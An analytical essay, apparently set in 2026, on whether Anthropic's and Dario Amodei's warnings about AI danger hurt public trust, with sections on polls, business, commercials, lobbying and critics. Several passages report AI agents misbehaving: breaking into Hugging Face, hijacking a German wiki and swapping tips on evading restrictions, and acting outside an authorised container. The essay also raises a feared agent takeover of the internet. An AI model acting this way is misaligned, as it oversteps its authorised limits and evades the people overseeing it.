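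But decades-old distrust of institutions can't by itself explain why opinion changed in particular years. Americans distrusted institutions in 2021, when 37% were mainly concerned about AI, and in 2023, when 52% were. They still distrusted them between 2023 and 2025, when Gallup found that they were becoming more willing to trust businesses with AI. Something else must have set off each change, though long-standing distrust may explain why people took the news badly.

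Some of the distrust is also newer than he suggests. In the annual Axios Harris Poll ranking of company reputations, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026 (Axios, 2026). President Trump returned to office between the two polls. Democrats who dislike the technology industry's closeness to him have a reason for distrust that is about two years old and unrelated to either man's theory.

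Comparisons between countries are a problem for both explanations. In a survey of 25 countries that Pew published in 2025, half of adults in the United States and half in Italy were more concerned than excited about AI, against 16% in South Korea. Italians had presumably heard much less from American AI executives than Americans had, so their equal concern counts against Baker. But South Korea ranked below the United States on the 2025 trust index from Edelman, a public relations firm. If distrust of institutions were enough to turn people against AI, South Koreans should be among the most hostile. In Britain, most people have a negative opinion of AI firms, though tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular, according to YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*

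Amodei also seems to be wrong that most people find the claim that AI will cure cancer deceptive. In Annenberg's survey, 57% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research and discoveries, and only 16% a negative one. It was the only one of the 13 areas in which optimists outnumbered pessimists. He may still be right about the cancer claim, since it is easier to believe that AI will help researchers than that it will cure cancer. But medicine, which Baker wanted him to lead with, is the subject on which the public is most willing to listen.

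### How much can anyone blame on the warnings?

Nobody can defensibly say what percentage of the public's distrust came from AI leaders' warnings, because no poll recorded what each person had heard and what they would have thought otherwise. The evidence supports different answers for different parts of the backlash. Warnings from AI leaders may have contributed to the 2023 jump in concern, but they arrived together with ChatGPT, and anyone dividing the effect between the two would be guessing. Amodei was so little known then that his own share must have been small.

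Public opinion of AI worsened by 8 points in Gallup's surveys and 11 in Quinnipiac's in 2025 and 2026, and AI leaders together could plausibly have contributed a few of those points. That would fit the experiments on persuasion, and the small change in September doesn't rule it out. Amodei alone could account for most of the increase only if he changed the minds of a remarkably large share of the people who had heard of him. His influence is most likely to appear in expectations about jobs, especially among the young and the highly educated.

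Warnings from AI leaders probably contributed almost nothing to the opposition to data centres. That opposition grew by 12 points in about four months while general pessimism about AI stayed level, and opponents talk mostly about electricity and water. Opposition to data centres does more than any other part of the backlash to stop AI companies from building, and it was the part that worried Baker most.

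## What have Anthropic's warnings brought it?

Anthropic has kept making money, whatever its warnings did to public opinion. In October 2026 investors were discussing a valuation of nearly $2 trillion, about 42 times its revenue, according to a senator's letter reported in Stan's *‘Panic-inducing’* (2026). That implies revenue of roughly $48 billion a year. Karpf (2026), who thinks Amodei has far too much power, still describes Anthropic in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* as winning the AI race, with two profitable quarters in a row.

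Most of the money comes from businesses, one of the audiences that Gioino thinks the safety talk impressed. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that owns part of Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that the company's share of business spending on language models had risen from 12% in 2023 to 40%, while OpenAI's had fallen from 50% to 27%.

### Does safety sell?

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, believes the market will reward safe AI. Briefly's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI* quotes her as telling an event held by the magazine WIRED, "No one says 'we want a less safe product.'" That is true, but nobody asks for a slower or more expensive product either, so the reward for safety depends on how much speed or money customers would give up to get it.

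Business customers also mean something different by safety. A bank wants a model that doesn't leak its clients' records or make up figures. The bank can check for this in a trial, and would value it just as much from a supplier whose chief executive never mentioned extinction. So when Gioino credits Anthropic's safety-first positioning with reassuring corporate buyers, some of that reassurance may come from an ordinary feature of the product.

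The timing also suggests that the warnings did little to win customers. Amodei testified to the Senate about regulating AI in July 2023, when Anthropic's share was small, and he was saying much the same two years later, after that share had more than tripled. Meanwhile, the models had improved a lot, especially at writing software. Asked about the competition in a 2026 interview, Amodei said that model quality was key.

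A reputation for safety could still sway buyers who see little difference between suppliers. If a third of buyers thought two suppliers' models equally good, and the reputation won Anthropic an extra one in ten of those buyers, Anthropic would gain about 3 percentage points of the market. I made up these fractions. A 3-point gain would be worth a great deal of money, but it would be a small part of a 28-point rise.

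The warnings may have helped more with hiring, which Gioino doesn't discuss. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many recruits joined because Anthropic was known for some responsible practice. He asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this the "Race to the Top". This is his own account, without figures, but it is plausible because good AI researchers are scarce and can choose their employer.

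Hiring people who take the danger seriously also has a downside, because they may decide that the company doesn't take it seriously enough. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation caused a stir in September, had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who backed him, still leads a safety team at Anthropic. Airlines rarely have this problem, because few mechanics tell the public that flying might kill everyone.

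The warnings did not put investors off. Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November and raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the largest such offering ever, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*. The valuation was about a quarter below the one in the senator's letter, but early talk about a share offering is often optimistic. Anthropic had also told investors a much happier story, boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion, as Karpf mentions. They may have bought the shares because of that number and ignored the paragraphs about extinction.

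### The burning house

Anthropic raised the danger most directly with ordinary consumers in its commercial "There's hope in hard questions". It opens with a burning house and also shows rows of tombstones, laboratory researchers and racks of computer equipment. Voices wonder aloud if anyone should trust AI, and what it will do to schools, to neighbourhoods and to people's idea of themselves as human. TechRadar's *'I thought it was satire'* reports that the voices belong to real people Anthropic interviewed. The Free Press Journal observes that the commercial ends on a more hopeful note. Its closing slogan is "Keep thinking".

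Anthropic's campaign website, *There's hope in hard questions*, is much gentler than the commercial. One of its speakers is Kamille, a substitute teacher and tattoo artist who waited six years for doctors to diagnose her chronic illness. She asks whether AI will help diagnose illnesses faster. Gioino would have had much less to object to if the commercial had opened with her instead of the fire.

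Sam Altman, who took the commercial for satire, is hardly neutral, as TechRadar points out, because he runs Anthropic's main competitor. He also had a reason to be annoyed even if the commercial worked, since any viewer it scared away from AI would be a lost customer for ChatGPT too.

Other viewers' YouTube comments on the video ranged from "pretty horrifying" to "the greatest commercial I've ever seen", and quite a few people just wanted more access to the latest Claude model. People who leave comments usually feel strongly, and many of these already used the product, so their comments are weak evidence of how the general audience Gioino worries about would react.

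A fair test would show the commercial to a random half of a large group, then ask everyone a week later how much they trusted Anthropic, OpenAI and AI in general. If trust in all three was lower among the people who had seen it, Gioino would be right about what viewers remember. If only trust in OpenAI was lower, Anthropic would have good reason to run it again. The research on two-sided messages gives some reason for pessimism, because the commercial raises far more questions than it answers.

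Anthropic had taken a very different approach in February. Its Super Bowl commercial mocked advertising in chatbots by showing a therapy session that turns into a sales pitch, and promised that Claude would carry no advertisements. Fortune (2026) quotes the marketing columnist Mark Ritson calling the campaign "the first piece of effective brand strategy the AI category has produced". The commercial also made viewers uneasy, but they could avoid chatbot advertising by switching to Claude, whereas switching would not protect them from mass unemployment. However, the praise came from marketing analysts, and Anthropic now has to keep its promise.

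Polls allow a rough comparison of Amodei's and Altman's reputations. In Verasight's April surveys, Amodei had fewer critics than Altman but was much less well known. In the August poll by CNBC and Generation Lab, young adults trusted Amodei slightly less than Altman. These results suggest that Amodei's warnings hadn't made him much more unpopular than Altman. They don't show that his reputation fell between April and August, because the surveys covered different people and asked different questions.

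### Amodei speaks up again

Eighteen days after Gioino advised him to talk less about danger, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay saying that the industry had to slow down. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI models were helping to build their successors. The second was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

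He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier AI company gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with governments' help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

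Amodei also explained why he hadn't supported calls for a slowdown in 2023. Models then couldn't deceive people or act coherently in the world, he said, so studying them for signs of danger would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that researchers could now learn a great deal from an extra year or two. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks he changed his mind for convenience, but it doesn't explain why the right time for a slowdown came when Anthropic was ahead.

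Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that the evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish their findings without its editorial control. The evaluators had begun work by November. This answers distrust better than another essay would, because people who think Amodei is lying about the danger or his company's precautions can read someone else's findings. Outside access also makes it harder for Anthropic to keep bad news secret, which gives the company a selfish reason to disclose it first.

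The company had recently been less forthcoming about its own faults. In July it disclosed several cybersecurity incidents involving its models. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, asked for details and called the reply "insufficient". In a letter of 2 September (Office of Representative Casar, 2026), he complained that Anthropic hadn't released the logs he had asked for or told him how often in the past year a model in use inside the company had acted outside its authorised container. There may be good security reasons for withholding logs. But it is easier for a company to warn about AI in general than to admit how often its own models misbehave, and the evaluators will be more valuable if they publish that number.

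The day after the essay appeared, Amodei went further in an interview on national television. The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* quotes him as saying that "For too long the industry lied" about AI's risks. The two airline presidents who met for dinner in 1938 were settling a quarrel over a hint about mountains, whereas Amodei was accusing his whole industry of dishonesty two months before selling shares in Anthropic, one of its leading companies.

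His accusation could support either side of the argument about trust. People who already suspect AI companies of lying may find it refreshing to hear the leader of one agree. But Anthropic is also an AI company, and viewers who don't follow the industry closely may remember only that AI companies lie. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll finished a week later, opinion of AI was barely worse than in August, so the interview didn't cause a large drop.

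### Is fear a lobbying strategy?

Republicans in Washington had long suspected Anthropic's motives. David Sacks accused it of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". When Amodei asked for mandatory testing in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse him of trying to lock in Anthropic's dominance or of using frightening scenarios as a marketing ploy.

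The rules he proposed would certainly cost money. According to The Decoder, they would require developers of the largest models to publish a safety framework, release a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. If all this cost $50 million a year, it would be about 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue but 10% of the revenue of a company that earned $500 million. Sacks's objection is therefore reasonable for medium-sized competitors that train very large models, but much weaker for start-ups, which the proposal would mostly not affect.

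An episode from the spring is difficult for both Sacks and Amodei. In October the Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal wrote to the administration about a plan its cyber office had drafted in May. Li Dan summarizes their letter in *共和党斥AI危险论，民主党质疑“大厂”影响特朗普AI政策*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The draft required 60 days of government testing for frontier models, then 75 days of use by a limited group, and allowed the government to block a model with unacceptable risks. Citing press reports, the senators wrote that executives from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI objected, and that the government then made the scheme voluntary.

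A company that wanted strict rules to crush its competitors should have welcomed that draft, and so should one that thought untested models might cause a catastrophe. Anthropic may have objected only to the length, since 135 days is a long time in this industry, and Amodei did call for mandatory testing in June. Even so, voters who had heard only his public warnings would have been surprised to learn that his company objected to the draft in private.

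Other critics suspect a financial motive. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI may want a slowdown because they are spending so heavily. Anthropic's two profitable quarters don't refute this, because a profitable company can still need enormous amounts of cash for computers. A slowdown would also benefit whichever company is ahead. Karpf is willing to suppose that Amodei's concern is genuine, but he doesn't think the industry should be allowed to police itself either way.

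The best evidence that Anthropic is sincere comes from choices that harmed the company. Early in 2026 the Trump administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. *Warner Leads Colleagues in Pressing for Answers on AI Companies' Engagements* (Office of Senator Warner, 2026) says the designation followed a dispute over the Defense Department's demand to use Anthropic's models with no restrictions at all, including for surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. A company that only pretended to worry would probably have given in. Hubinger also seems exasperated at not being believed when he writes in his post that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" But people can sincerely hold beliefs that serve their interests, and Amodei's proposals could be unwise even if he means what he says.

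### What Washington did

President Trump rejected the call to slow down. *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions* (Edelson, 2026) reported on 14 September that he had attacked Amodei and other executives who wanted regulation, under a headline that quoted "a sick conspiracy". *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (PBS News, 2026) described the industry's warnings as "slamming into political intransigence".

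Congress was more receptive, though largely because of Coxon. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits his post with bringing three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind the same bill. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their bill. Coxon had just given up his job, so it was hard to accuse him of trying to win business for Anthropic.

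By November Amodei could point to some results. The White House had issued an Accord on Super Intelligence that advocated steps like his outside evaluators, and it had agreed with China on a hotline for reporting incidents. But the accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", while Warren and Blumenthal regard it as industry-led self-regulation and no substitute for law. Politicians were also reacting to the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation, so it is hard to say how much of this Amodei's warnings achieved.

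Amodei's warnings also gave opponents something to use against him. On 5 October Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, criticised his "alarmist approach" in a letter to him. Moreno quoted Coxon, Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction, and Amodei's remark to CNN that he agreed with Coxon "on far more than I disagree with him". Moreno wrote that he couldn't understand how Anthropic could ask Americans to invest their savings while telling them that its product might lead to their extinction. He called such talk "panic-inducing" and urged Amodei to emphasise how the technology could improve people's lives, strengthen national security and defend against AI threats.

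Moreno's question is fair, but his advice doesn't answer it. If the product might kill its investors, they are no safer when the chief executive talks about national security instead. He noticed an inconsistency between warning about AI and building it, and a company could remove that inconsistency by stopping either one.

In a letter published by his office, Senator Bernie Sanders reminded AI companies of their promises to stop if their models reached a critical level of risk. He declared that the moment had come and asked Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg to "stand by your words" and pause. Amodei's warnings have led one senator to tell him to stop talking and another to ask him to pause AI development, but he has done neither. In November he wrote that a pause was infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

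### The people who were supposed to trust him

By the autumn, many safety researchers did not trust Anthropic's motives, though Gioino had assumed they always would. Some think Amodei understates the problem. When he called for a slower pace, several lawmakers replied that this wasn't enough and asked for liability laws and a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *'Hit the Brakes'* (2026). Amodei has been rude about the critics furthest from him on this side, the "doomers", who claim to prove logically that nobody can make AI safe. The Decoder quotes him as calling their arguments "gobbledegook". He was as harsh about business leaders who dismiss every safety concern as an attempt to control the industry.

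On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a statement against the company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". It accuses the company of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

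More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, several AI safety specialists and Holly Elmore, who runs the American branch of the campaign group PauseAI. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, also signed. He and Elmore presumably want Anthropic to do opposite things, so the statement is a poor guide to how the company should behave. It is better evidence of how many informed people have stopped giving Anthropic the benefit of the doubt, though the signatories chose themselves and nobody counted the experts who declined.

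The signatories object to Anthropic's reassurance that it is the careful company, because they think its conduct contradicts this. They were not asking it to say less about danger, and their complaint depends on the danger being real, or at least on Anthropic believing that it is. Their clearest example, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules that ties more powerful models to stricter safeguards, modelled on the tiers of precautions in biology laboratories. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the policy's unilateral commitments to pause, and seven months later Amodei was asking the whole industry to slow down.

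He answers that a careful company can do more good by leading the field. If Anthropic paused alone, he says, less careful competitors would overtake it and nobody would copy its practices. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field, and that the company has made many mistakes in managing this tension. But when Anthropic made the commitment, it could have foreseen that competitors wouldn't wait. Pan Am's managers also had reasons for not matching every bag with a passenger, but they would have been better off if they had never advertised that they did.

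The statement had no obvious effect on the share offering the next day. Most investors were probably more interested in revenue, and some may have been relieved to read that Anthropic was racing. The statement could matter more for hiring, because researchers who join for the safety practices are the most likely to know someone who signed it.

### Has cheerfulness worked better?

OpenAI tried a softer tone in April 2026. After a week of violence connected with hostility to AI, Altman asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", in a post quoted by Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*. The request was understandable, but Altman had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, so listeners could wonder which view he held. The softer tone didn't last very well either, since in September he responded favourably to Amodei's essay on slowing down.

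Saying less also left OpenAI open to criticism. Before the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed, its agents had hijacked a German programming wiki, where they made more than 15,000 edits and swapped tips on evading restrictions. According to Nolan, OpenAI kept quiet about this until researchers found out. Hiding an incident like that while sounding calm in public gives people good reason to distrust reassuring companies.

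Others in the industry have paid to promote AI's benefits. In late 2025 Build American AI, a group connected to a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced a $10 million advertising campaign to do this. Over the following months, Gallup and Quinnipiac found Americans becoming more pessimistic about AI. The campaign didn't necessarily fail, because opinion might have been worse without it, and $10 million doesn't buy much attention in a country of more than 340 million people. But if Amodei's warnings are to blame because opinion got worse while he was making them, the same reasoning would blame the advertisements too.

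Baker, an investor, made a positive case for data centres on X, but the industry still lost local ballot measures in November. One investor's argument was unlikely to decide a small town's vote on water and electricity.

Amodei has also tried sounding optimistic, more than his critics notice. In August he dismissed the promise to cure cancer as a cliché. Four weeks later he opened his essay on slowing down by predicting that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. He added that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he had survived an early cancer. This was close to the message about medicine that Baker had asked for, and more personal than anything in the commercials, but the headlines were about slowing down.
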